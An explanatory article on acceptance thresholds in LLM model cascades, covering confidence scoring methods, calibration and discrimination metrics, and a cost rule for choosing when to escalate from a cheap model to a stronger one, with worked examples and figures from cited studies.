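# Acceptance thresholds in model cascades and the reliability of a model's self-evaluation

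## What does an acceptance threshold do in a model cascade?

A model cascade is an ordered set of models, cheapest first, in which each model either returns its answer or passes the query on to the next one. Engineers build cascades out of large language models mostly to save money. A cheap model answers many queries as well as an expensive one does, so the expensive one should run only when the cheap one has probably got the answer wrong. Because nobody knows at that point whether the answer is wrong, the system uses a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. The acceptance threshold is the lowest score at which the system returns the answer. If the score is below the threshold, the system escalates the query to the next, stronger model.

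In autumn 2026 OpenAI charged 100 times as much for its gpt-6-astra model as for gpt-6-luna. A million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) cost 10 dollars with gpt-6-astra and 10 cents with gpt-6-luna, while a million output tokens cost 50 dollars and 50 cents respectively. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared two-model cascades with single models at the same budget, using eight models and five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and code. The cascades scored on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points higher than the best single model the budget could pay for.

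### One query, step by step

With two models the procedure runs like this:

1. The cheap model receives the query and writes an answer.
2. The system computes a confidence score for that answer, usually between 0 and 1. The score may come from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, from a number the model states in its reply, or from some other source.
3. The system compares the score with the threshold.
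4. If the score reaches the threshold, the user gets the cheap model's answer and the stronger model never runs. If it falls short, the stronger model answers the query, and the user gets that answer whatever its score.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the same loop for any number of models, with one threshold for each model except the last, which has no model to defer to.

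The cheap model runs on every query, so the average cost per query is the cheap model's cost plus the escalation rate times the strong model's cost. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) reports these costs for 2,100 decisions from Khan Academy, an online education provider, on whether a high-school student explaining a maths problem to a chatbot had met a grading criterion. The small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a judgement and a confidence from 0 to 100. Decisions with a confidence below 0.77, on a scale of 0 to 1, went to the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku cost 1.64 dollars per thousand decisions and Opus 9.49 dollars. With 7% of decisions escalated, the cascade cost about 1.64 + 0.07 × 9.49 = 2.30 dollars per thousand, which is 76% less than sending everything to Opus. By the same arithmetic, this pair would have saved money at any escalation rate below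 about 83%.

The cascade agreed with human graders nearly as well as Opus alone did. Burleigh measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and got 0.802 for the cascade and 0.819 for Opus alone. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 0.039 to a gain of 0.005, so a small real loss is quite possible. The median wait fell from 5.3 seconds to 2.1, although escalated decisions had to go through both models in turn.

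Unlike a router, which picks one model based on the query before any model has answered, a cascade gets an answer from a cheaper model first. The cascade can then judge the answer itself, but it pays for that answer even if it discards it. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) survey both approaches in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* and note that production systems often combine them.

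The idea is older than language models. Alpaydin and Kaynak (1998), in *Cascading Classifiers*, read handwritten digits with a fast linear model and kept its answer if the probability of the top digit exceeded a threshold. Otherwise, a slower method compared the digit with stored examples. At a threshold of 0.99, only 18% of test digits needed the slower method. Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, chained 38 stages to find faces in images, and the average image region passed through fewer than two of them. Unlike the linear model, an early stage could only reject a region as "not a face" and could not confirm a face on its own. Cascades of commercial language models followed in 2023. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024), the journal version of that early work, reported savings of up to 98% over the best single model at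 equal quality.

### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold can accept a wrong answer, which is a false acceptance, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the threshold accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

A false acceptance gives the user a wrong answer, while a false rejection usually only adds a second call and some waiting. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) bases its method on this asymmetry and argues that escalation cannot itself cause an error, because only acceptance commits the system to an answer. That is true of the threshold's own decision, but the user sees the final answer, and a stronger model will sometimes miss a query that the cheaper one had right. Bouchard's formula for the gain from escalation therefore separates the queries where escalation corrects a wrong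 answer from those where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Suppose a cheap model answers five queries. It gets three right, with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, and two wrong, with scores of 0.80 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.75 accepts the answers at 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80 and escalates the other two queries to a stronger model. It accepts one of the two wrong answers, so the false acceptance rate is 1/2. It rejects one of the three correct answers, so the false rejection rate is 1/3.

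These three rates are easy to confuse because they have different denominators. Half of the wrong answers were accepted, a third of the accepted answers were wrong, and a fifth of all queries ended in an accepted wrong answer. The last rate is the accepted-error risk, the chance that a random query receives a wrong answer that some model's threshold accepted.

Moving the threshold changes the error rates as follows:

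| Threshold | Accepted scores | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.82 | 0.95, 0.85 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.75 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.80 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.65 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | all five | 1 | 0 |

For these five answers, 0.75 is a worse threshold than either 0.82 or 0.65. Raising it to 0.82 rejects the wrong answer that 0.75 accepts, without losing any correct ones. Lowering it to 0.65 accepts one more correct answer and no more wrong ones. The choice between 0.82 and 0.65 depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a second call. The scores themselves prevent any threshold from bringing both rates to zero, because a wrong answer scored 0.80 and a correct one scored 0.70.

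### Discrimination: are the scores in the right order?

Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever their absolute size. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

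The five answers form six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer (3 × 2). The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except one, where it scores 0.70 and the incorrect answer scores 0.80, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The curve in AUROC's full name plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it (*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, 2026). The rows of the table above are points on this curve. For the five answers, the curve is a staircase with height 2/3 over the left half and height 1 over the right half, so the area is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 again. AUROC summarizes the ranking over all thresholds, but a cascade uses only one, so two scores with the same AUROC can accept different shares of correct and wrong answers at that threshold.

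### Calibration: do the numbers mean what they appear to mean?

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. The standard illustration, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), is a model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 of them right. The five scores average 0.78, but accuracy is only 0.60, so the model is overconfident by 0.18.

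Comparing two averages can hide errors that cancel out, with some scores too high and others too low. Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with this by sorting the answers into groups, or bins, with similar scores and comparing confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

The result depends on the bins. If the scale from 0 to 1 has two equal bins, all five answers fall in the upper one and ECE is 0.18. The same scores give an ECE of 0.26 with five bins and 0.38 with ten, where each answer has its own bin. Using only five answers exaggerates the problem, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that it affects ECE in general and that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

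The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In this example it is (0.05² + 0.15² + 0.30² + 0.80² + 0.60²) ÷ 5 = 0.223, and most of that comes from the wrong answer at 0.80. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into a calibration part, a resolution part (how far accuracy differs between high and low scores) and an uncertainty part, which depends only on the model's overall accuracy. An engineer therefore can't tell from a single Brier score whether a poor result comes from poorly calibrated scores or from a bad ranking.

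### Good ranking with bad calibration, and the reverse

Keep the same three correct and two wrong answers, and change only the scores:

| Scores of correct answers | Scores of wrong answers | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.223 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.95 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.365 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.240 |

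The scores in the second row are far too high, with a mean of 0.97 for a model that is right 60% of the time. But every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, so a threshold of 0.965 accepts all the correct answers and escalates the rest. A threshold of 0.75 would accept all five answers.

Giving every answer a score of 0.60 produces perfect calibration, because 60% of the answers are correct. But it is useless to a cascade, because every threshold either accepts all the answers or escalates all of them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this same constant score to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. The constant score also gets a better ECE and Brier score than the perfectly ranked set, so an engineer who chose between them by either measure alone would pick the constant score.

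Real models show the same split in milder form. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) asked models whether their own answers were correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Qwen3-30B had an AUROC of 0.787 and an ECE of 0.026 on GSM8K (school maths problems). Gemma3-4B had nearly the same AUROC, 0.775, but an ECE of 0.411 on TriviaQA (trivia questions). Task difficulty explains part of the difference in ECE. Qwen got 96% of the maths problems right, while Gemma got 53% of the trivia questions right. At 96% accuracy, a model can say "Yes" to almost everything and still look calibrated.

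A threshold also rejects many correct answers when a model is well calibrated but its scores only moderately separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding enough low-scored answers to cut its error rate to 5% meant losing 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. Their model declines to answer these questions, whereas a cascade would send them to the stronger model and pay for each call.

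Researchers disagree about which property matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the numbers are meaningful. Yona and colleagues want evaluations to put discrimination first. In a cascade, which property matters more depends on how the engineer chooses the threshold. An engineer with a calibration set (queries with known correct answers, held back for this purpose) can try every threshold and keep the best. Only the order of the scores matters in that case. If 0.18 were subtracted from all five scores in the example, a threshold of 0.57 would give the same decisions that 0.75 gave before. Without a calibration set, the engineer has to treat the scores as probabilities, so that a threshold of 0.8 means "accept answers that are at least 80% likely to be right". This requires calibrated scores. Burleigh adds that a threshold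 tuned on calibrated scores is more likely to carry over to a new setting.

One of the two faults is easier to repair than the other. Burleigh swept the thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 for three pairs of models and ended up with 0.77 for Claude Haiku, 0.80 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.99 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the same confidence value means different things from different models. The sweep corrected for this in the first two. The Gemini model's ECE was 0.097, which does not look alarming, but the model used only three distinct confidence values, nearly all close to 1, and its AUROC was 0.678. No threshold brought that cascade's kappa within 0.02 of the large model's.

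## How does a model produce a score for its own answer?

A language model returns text, so an engineer who needs a confidence score must either derive it from the probabilities the model assigned to that text or ask the model for it. Self-evaluation means any confidence score that a model gives its own answer, so it covers both methods. The usual scores fall into four families. The table compares what each family requires and whether it works on a closed model, which users can access only through the provider's interface.

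| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Extra calls | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the tokens of the answer | A log-probability or a margin | None | Only if the provider returns token probabilities |
| P(True) | The question, the answer and a request to judge it | A probability that the answer is correct | One, with one token of output | Only if the provider returns token probabilities |
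| Verbalized confidence | A request for a number or a phrase | A number or phrase in the model's text | None with the answer, one if asked later | Yes |
| Repetition | The same question, or the same check, several times | The share of matching answers or of "correct" verdicts | One per repeat | Yes |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities already exist when the answer is finished, so a score can be computed from them without running the model again.

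For a classifier the recipe is simple: take the probability of the predicted class, and pass the case on if it is too low. This is Chow's rule, from 1970. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, studied two ways of carrying it over to text. If the tokens of an answer had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each given the question and the tokens before it, the two scores are:

summed log-probability = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

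average log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

The sum of the token log probabilities is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Exponentiating the average of the token log probabilities gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens favors short answers. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.9. A 3-token answer then has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.73, and a 20-token answer has 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the cascade accepts the short answer and escalates the long one, even though their per-token probabilities are the same. Averaging the log-probabilities gives both answers the same score, −0.105, which converts back to a probability of 0.9.

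Averaging can hide a single uncertain token. If 19 tokens of a 20-token answer have a probability of 0.99 and the last, a year, has 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.91. That is slightly higher than for a 20-token answer with 0.9 for every token. The probability of the whole answer is also higher, at 0.17 compared with 0.12. Both scores rank the first answer as safer, although the model was close to guessing the year, the only token that mattered. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can be rightly sure of the articles and grammar in a factual answer, while the user cares about the names.

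The experiments used FLAN-T5, a family of models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of 2026. When FLAN-T5 Base translated from French to English, escalation based on the summed score sent mostly long outputs to the larger model. Using the average overcorrected and sent mostly short ones. Length was of some use as a signal, because the longest translations often got stuck repeating a phrase and a larger model could have done better on those, but the sum gave it too much weight.

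Gupta and colleagues replaced the sum and the average with quantiles. The system sorts an answer's token log-probabilities and takes the value at a fixed position. The 0 quantile is the log-probability of the least likely token, so the score in the example above would depend only on the doubtful year. The 0.8 quantile is the value that 80% of the tokens do not exceed. In the translations, the 0 quantile identified repetitions and unknown characters. The 0.8 quantile made the system more likely to escalate short outputs, because token probabilities tended to rise as a sentence went on and a short output consists mostly of early, uncertain tokens.

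No single quantile worked best on every dataset. The team scored each rule by the cascade's quality averaged over all escalation rates. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 0.8 quantile scored 0.691, while the sum scored 0.627, worse than escalating at random. On questions in Swahili, the sum did better, scoring 0.170 to the quantile's 0.140. The team then trained a small neural network to combine many quantiles with the sum and the average. It scored 0.711 on MNLI and 0.163 on the Swahili questions, slightly below the sum. Across the 17 datasets, it was the most consistent rule.

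That network learned something slightly different from confidence. On tasks with a right answer, its training label was 1 only when the large model was correct and the small one wrong. A question that both models miss therefore counts as one to keep, since escalating it would waste money. Adding internal signals from the large model raised the MNLI figure to 0.722, but the system then has to run part of the large model on every query. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) later tried the average, minimum, maximum, sum and two quantiles on a small model that handled several tasks, and found the 0.4 quantile a comparable choice.

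A different score uses the runner-up at each position. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, defines the margin of a token as the probability of the likeliest token minus that of the second likeliest, and averages the margins over the answer:

u = 1 − (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) ÷ n

Here u measures uncertainty, and 1 − u serves as the confidence score. The margin distinguishes cases with the same top probability. If the most likely token has probability 0.50 and the next has 0.45, the margin is 0.05 and the second token was almost as likely. If the next has 0.02, the margin is 0.48 and no single alternative came close. Kotte used the score for a 4-billion-parameter model that turned photo searches into structured records with fields such as camera, lens and aperture, where a few tokens decide whether the record is right. But u is still an average, so one doubtful token can also have little effect on the score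 of a long answer.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) uses the highest probability among the valid answer letters as the score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) computes the summed or average log-probability of each option's full text, then applies softmax to turn these scores into shares that add up to 1. The largest share is the confidence score. With four options, it cannot fall below 0.25, so a threshold of 0.2 would accept every answer.

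All of this depends on access to the token probabilities, which engineers have with open-weight models. Among closed models, access varies by provider and even by setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A cascade from Luna to Astra needs a score only from Luna, so it can use token probabilities if Luna answers without reasoning first. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes how to get the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives from Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's interface ignores requests for token probabilities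 and always returns the field empty.

### P(True)

Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write the exact words of its answer. A correct answer may therefore score low just because the model could have phrased it in many other ways. P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues studied in 2022, avoids this by asking the model whether its answer is correct. In a second call, the same model receives the original question and its own answer, with an instruction to reply "True" or "False". The score is the probability it assigns to "True". A second call in which a model checks its own answer is called self-verification.

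Phalod computes the score from the two logits at the point where the reply would begin:

P(True) = σ(logit of "True" − logit of "False"), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula in effect ignores every token except "True" and "False". Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60, "False" 0.15, and all other tokens together 0.25. The difference between the logits is log(0.60 ÷ 0.15) = 1.39, and σ(1.39) = 0.80, which equals 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15). Using the raw 0.60 would confuse doubt about the answer with the chance that the reply begins with some other token.

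"True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front can be separate tokens, so Phalod adds up the probabilities of the common variants for each label before comparing them. The system only reads the distribution over the next token, so the model doesn't need to write any text.

The verdict is one token long whether the answer has 3 tokens or 20, so the answer's length no longer biases the score arithmetically. A model may still judge long answers differently from short ones. Zellinger and colleagues use the same method for free-form answers, with "Y" and "N" as the verdicts, and keep the answer-letter probability for multiple choice.

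Relative to the answer, the second call costs less when the answer is long. With gpt-6-luna, answering a 200-token question in 300 tokens costs 0.017 cents. For the check, the model reads the question, the answer and perhaps 50 tokens of instructions, then writes one token. This costs 0.0056 cents, a third of the price of the answer. If the answer is only 3 tokens long, the check costs about a fifth more than the answer. In both cases the user waits for a second round trip.

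### Verbalized confidence

A model can also state how confident it is, in words or as a number. This method, called verbalized confidence, works on any model that returns text. In the version that takes the least compute, the model gives its confidence along with the answer, as in the cascade that Burleigh tested. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did the same with trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each returned a short answer and a confidence score in one structured reply, so scoring added a few output tokens and no extra call.

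A model can instead be asked to rate its answer after giving it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model a multiple-choice question, the options and the model's own answer in a separate pass. The model then chose one of ten ordered classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. With ten classes, a threshold can divide the answers at no more than nine points. Letting the model choose any number from 0 to 100 allows more division points, but models may use only a few of the values, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did in Burleigh's test.

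Two papers can report "P(True)" for the same model and mean different measurements. Meyer and colleagues have the model write the probability as a number in a second call, because they chose to work without access to logits. This is verbalized confidence, requested after the answer, and a closed model can supply it. Phalod's P(True) comes from the logits and never appears in the text.

The wording of the request also affects the score. Meyer and colleagues kept 99 questions and their answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in two equivalent ways. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from 1. The new scores differed from the original second-call scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. At a threshold of 0.8, this changed the decision for 4 to 9 of the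 99 answers, depending on the model and the prompt. Editing the prompt after choosing a threshold therefore has much the same effect as changing the threshold.

### Repetition

The remaining family makes no use of stated or internal probabilities. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and counts how often the answers agree. Meyer and colleagues drew three additional answers and used:

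agreement = (number of extra answers that match the original) ÷ 3

This score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so thresholds of 0.7 and 0.99 make identical decisions. More samples give a finer scale but take more computation. The system also needs a rule for what counts as a match. For names and numbers, it can compare the text after standardizing spelling and known aliases. Longer answers can have the same meaning in different words. For these, Gupta and colleagues point to semantic entropy, a method that first groups the sampled answers by meaning.

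The samples must also be able to differ. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at 0 the model picks the most likely token every time. Meyer and colleagues set it to 0.8 for DeepSeek's repeated answers but used the provider's default for Sonnet, because that endpoint did not accept a temperature setting. Such limits are now common. OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting whenever GPT-6 models reason before answering, and Anthropic's compatibility layer returns an error for any value below 1 on recent Claude models. That layer also returns only one answer per request, so each sample requires a separate call.

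Three extra samples roughly quadruple the cost of the cheap model. Whether that is affordable depends on the price gap between the two models. Four answers from gpt-6-luna cost 4% of one equally long answer from gpt-6-astra. For the pair in Burleigh's test, four Haiku calls would cost about 69% as much as one Opus call. That cascade would save money only if it escalated fewer than about 31% of queries, compared with 83% for a single Haiku call. The samples can run at the same time, so response time need not increase as much as cost.

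A system can also ask the model several times whether the same answer is correct and use the share of "correct" verdicts as the score, as in AutoMix, a method for building cascades. This estimates something like P(True) for a closed model that doesn't provide token probabilities. The estimate is noisy when the number of checks is small. For example, suppose a model has a 70% chance of calling a particular answer correct on each independent check. With eight checks and a threshold of 0.75, the answer needs at least six "correct" verdicts, so the system will accept it about 55% of the time and escalate it otherwise.

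### Why two scores cannot share a threshold

In the earlier example of a 20-token answer, every token has a probability of 0.9. If the runner-up at each position has a probability of 0.06 and two of three extra samples match the answer, the probability of the whole answer is 0.12, the geometric mean is 0.90, the average margin is 0.84 and the agreement is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.8, a cascade would accept this answer if it used the geometric mean or the margin, but escalate it if it used the whole-answer probability or the agreement.

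The evidence suggests that these four scores don't all measure the same quantity, so a formula may not be able to convert one into another. Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the calibrated token probability and verbalized confidence for each answer. They then let the models decline to answer. Verbalized confidence helped predict when a model would decline, even when the analysis controlled for token probability. The two scores therefore contain partly different information, and answers with the same token probability can have different stated confidences.

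Scores from the same family do not transfer between models either, as the different thresholds for Burleigh's three small models showed. Summed log-probability also fails to transfer because models split text into tokens differently. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the same answer has a probability of 0.12 under a model that splits it into 20 tokens and 0.07 under one that splits it into 25. Zellinger and colleagues therefore give each model in a cascade its own threshold. Kotte warns that even with one model and one score, a threshold that works on one workload often fails on another.

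Labelled data can put the scores on a common scale. Kotte uses isotonic regression to fit a step function from the margin score u to the observed share of wrong answers, so the estimated chance of error never falls as u rises. Zellinger and colleagues fit a logistic regression to each model's raw score, using about 300 examples. If the fit is good, answers with equal calibrated scores are equally likely to be right, whichever model produced them, at least on queries like those in the calibration set. The best threshold can still differ between models because it also depends on what the next model costs and how often it would correct the mistake.

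## Where should the threshold sit between a cheap model and a stronger one?

Once the cheap model has answered, the system can return that answer and risk a mistake, or pay for a second answer that may also be wrong. The best threshold is the score at which these two options cost the same on average. It depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the cheap model's answer is right
- q, the chance that the stronger model would be right
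- L, the cost of giving the user a wrong answer
- g, the cost of escalating, which includes the second call and any cost of waiting for it

### The cost rule

Accepting the cheap answer costs nothing if it is right and L if it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. Escalating always costs g, and the stronger model is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is g + (1 − q)L. Accepting is the better choice, or an equally good one, when

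(1 − p)L ≤ g + (1 − q)L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

p ≥ q − g/L

The threshold is therefore q − g/L. Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time, escalation costs 2 cents and a wrong answer costs 20 cents. The threshold is then 0.90 − 0.02/0.20 = 0.80. If p is 0.85, accepting costs 0.15 × 20 = 3 cents on average and escalating costs 2 + 0.10 × 20 = 4 cents, so the system should accept. If p is 0.75, accepting costs 5 cents and escalating still costs 4, so it should escalate.

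The rule needs calibrated scores, because a score that runs too high or too low moves the real cut-off away from the intended one. The table changes one quantity at a time:

| Change | q | g | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | $0.02 | $0.20 | 0.80 |
| Better strong model | 0.95 | $0.02 | $0.20 | 0.85 |
| Worse strong model | 0.80 | $0.02 | $0.20 | 0.70 |
| Cheaper escalation | 0.90 | $0.01 | $0.20 | 0.85 |
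| Dearer escalation | 0.90 | $0.05 | $0.20 | 0.65 |
| Costlier errors | 0.90 | $0.02 | $2.00 | 0.89 |
| Cheaper errors | 0.90 | $0.02 | $0.05 | 0.50 |
| Trivial errors | 0.90 | $0.02 | $0.02 | below 0 |

The threshold rises and falls by the same amount as q, and it depends on g and L only through their ratio. As errors get more expensive, the threshold approaches q but never exceeds it. Even if a mistake would be ruinous, an answer with a 93% chance of being right should not go to a model with a 90% chance. If a wrong answer costs less than g/q, which is 2.2 cents here, no answer is worth escalating.

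The user's wait can affect the threshold more than the price of the second call does. If that call takes six seconds and the operator values a minute of the user's time at 50 cents, the wait adds 5 cents to g and lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.55.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the special case where the query goes to a person whose judgement counts as correct. Then q is 1 and the threshold is 1 − g/L, or 0.75 if an error costs four times as much as asking. They also tested whether language models apply such a rule when deciding whether to escalate. Each prompt included the likely accuracy of the model's prediction. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. Stating the cost ratio and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of cost-optimal decisions from 65% to 87%. Comparing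 a score with 0.75 in ordinary code avoids errors in applying the rule, although the score itself may still be wrong.

The rule omits the cheap model's own cost because the system has already incurred it. But if the system can interrupt the cheap model partway through its answer, it can still avoid the cost of the remaining tokens. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a finished answer and, for an unfinished one, adds the cost of the remaining tokens divided by L. In a simulation with 40-token answers, this extended rule escalated too early. Its threshold at the first token was 0.828, but the cheap model was right only 60% of the time on average, so the rule escalated 62% of queries after one token. A policy that also counted the value of seeing more tokens before deciding cost less and was more accurate (96.0% versus 93.4%).

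### Trying thresholds on labelled queries

Engineers often don't know p and q well enough to use the formula. They can instead run both models on every query in a calibration set and record the answers, scores and costs. They can then use these records to simulate the cascade at any threshold without calling either model again.

The engineer still has to decide what counts as best. It could be the highest accuracy within a budget, the lowest cost that meets an accuracy target, or the lowest total cost when each error has a price. These criteria are closely related. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every cap on the escalation rate corresponds to some ratio between the cost of escalating and the cost of an error. A team that sets a budget has therefore implicitly put a price on errors.

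Burleigh used an accuracy target for the Khan Academy grading cascades. Burleigh first discarded every threshold for which another was both cheaper and more accurate, then chose the cheapest remaining one that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. The chosen thresholds were close, at 0.80 for the GPT pair and 0.77 for the Claude pair, but the GPT pair escalated 47% of decisions and saved 49% of its large model's cost, while the Claude pair escalated 7% and saved 76%.

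The cost rule can also be used to work out how much a wrong grade must cost for a given threshold to be optimal. Opus cost about 0.95 cents per decision and agreed with the human majority 92.9% of the time. If Haiku's confidence is taken as a probability, a threshold of 0.77 is optimal when g/L = 0.929 − 0.77 = 0.159, which means a wrong grade costs about 6 cents. But Opus did much worse on the decisions that Haiku escalated, with a kappa of 0.471 compared with 0.819 overall. If Opus were right on only 80% of them, the same threshold would be optimal only if a wrong grade cost about 32 cents. An engineer who uses the formula therefore needs q, the strong model's accuracy, for the queries near the threshold, and its average accuracy can be a poor substitute.

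A threshold also looks better on the data used to choose it than on new data. Burleigh checked for this by repeatedly choosing the threshold on 80% of the decisions and testing it on the other 20%. The Claude cascade's kappa was 0.804 in this test and 0.802 in the original one, and the chosen threshold barely moved. But Burleigh had 2,100 labelled decisions, and a smaller set may contain few that help choose between nearby thresholds. Moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 affects only the answers that score between the two. If 5% of answers do, the choice would rest on about 12 of 250 labelled queries. A threshold that meets an accuracy target on the calibration set may also miss it later, a problem that conformal methods address.

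*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applied a stricter version of this test to cascades that grade text. The first stage was a decision model, which scores a fixed list of verdicts in one pass without writing text. The researchers split each of nine datasets in half 50 times, choosing thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. On most datasets, a cascade that matched the best language-model judge cost less than half as much, but accuracy hardly improved. With one of the two decision models as the first stage, the average gain over the best single judge never exceeded 1.5 points, and on six datasets the cascades trailed that judge by 0.1 to 7.3 points.

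### When errors cost more than the cascade saves

The cost rule applies after the cheap model has run, so it can't settle whether running the cheap model was a good idea. For that, the engineer has to compare the whole cascade with the strong model alone. If the cascade is cheaper but makes more mistakes, the two break even at

L = saving per query ÷ extra wrong answers per query

Burleigh's Claude cascade saved 7.19 dollars per thousand decisions. If it made five more errors per thousand than Opus alone, the break-even cost of an error would be 7.19 ÷ 5 = 1.44 dollars. If each error cost more than that, Opus alone would be the better choice.

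In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) estimated such break-even prices from experiments. They defined the price of error as the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake, and added a price for waiting. For each combination of prices, they chose the threshold with the lowest total cost. They used 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, half for choosing thresholds and half for evaluation. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4.1 answered first and scored its own answer by P(True). Qwen3 235B, a slower model that reasons at length, answered the escalated questions.

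In general, Qwen3 alone beat the cascades once an error cost more than 10 cents, if waiting was free. Pricing the wait favoured the cascades, which skip the slow model whenever they accept an answer:

| Price of a minute's wait | Error price above which the large model alone is generally better |
|---|---|
| $0 | $0.10 |
| $0.50 | $10 |
| $10 | $1,000 |

Zellinger and Thomson estimate that a wrong medical diagnosis costs about $333. They multiply a malpractice payout of $500,000 by a 1 in 1,500 chance that an error leads to a claim. The estimate is probably far too low because it leaves out the harm to the patient. Even this estimate is well above the first two break-even prices in the table. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually use the most powerful model available.

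The cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as the first model was an exception to this pattern. It beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, including error prices of up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than Llama 3.3 70B on these questions, but its P(True) scores were much better at identifying its mistakes. This fits the cost rule, because when errors are very expensive, a cascade should keep only the answers on which the cheap model is at least as likely to be right as the strong one, and it needs a good score to find them.

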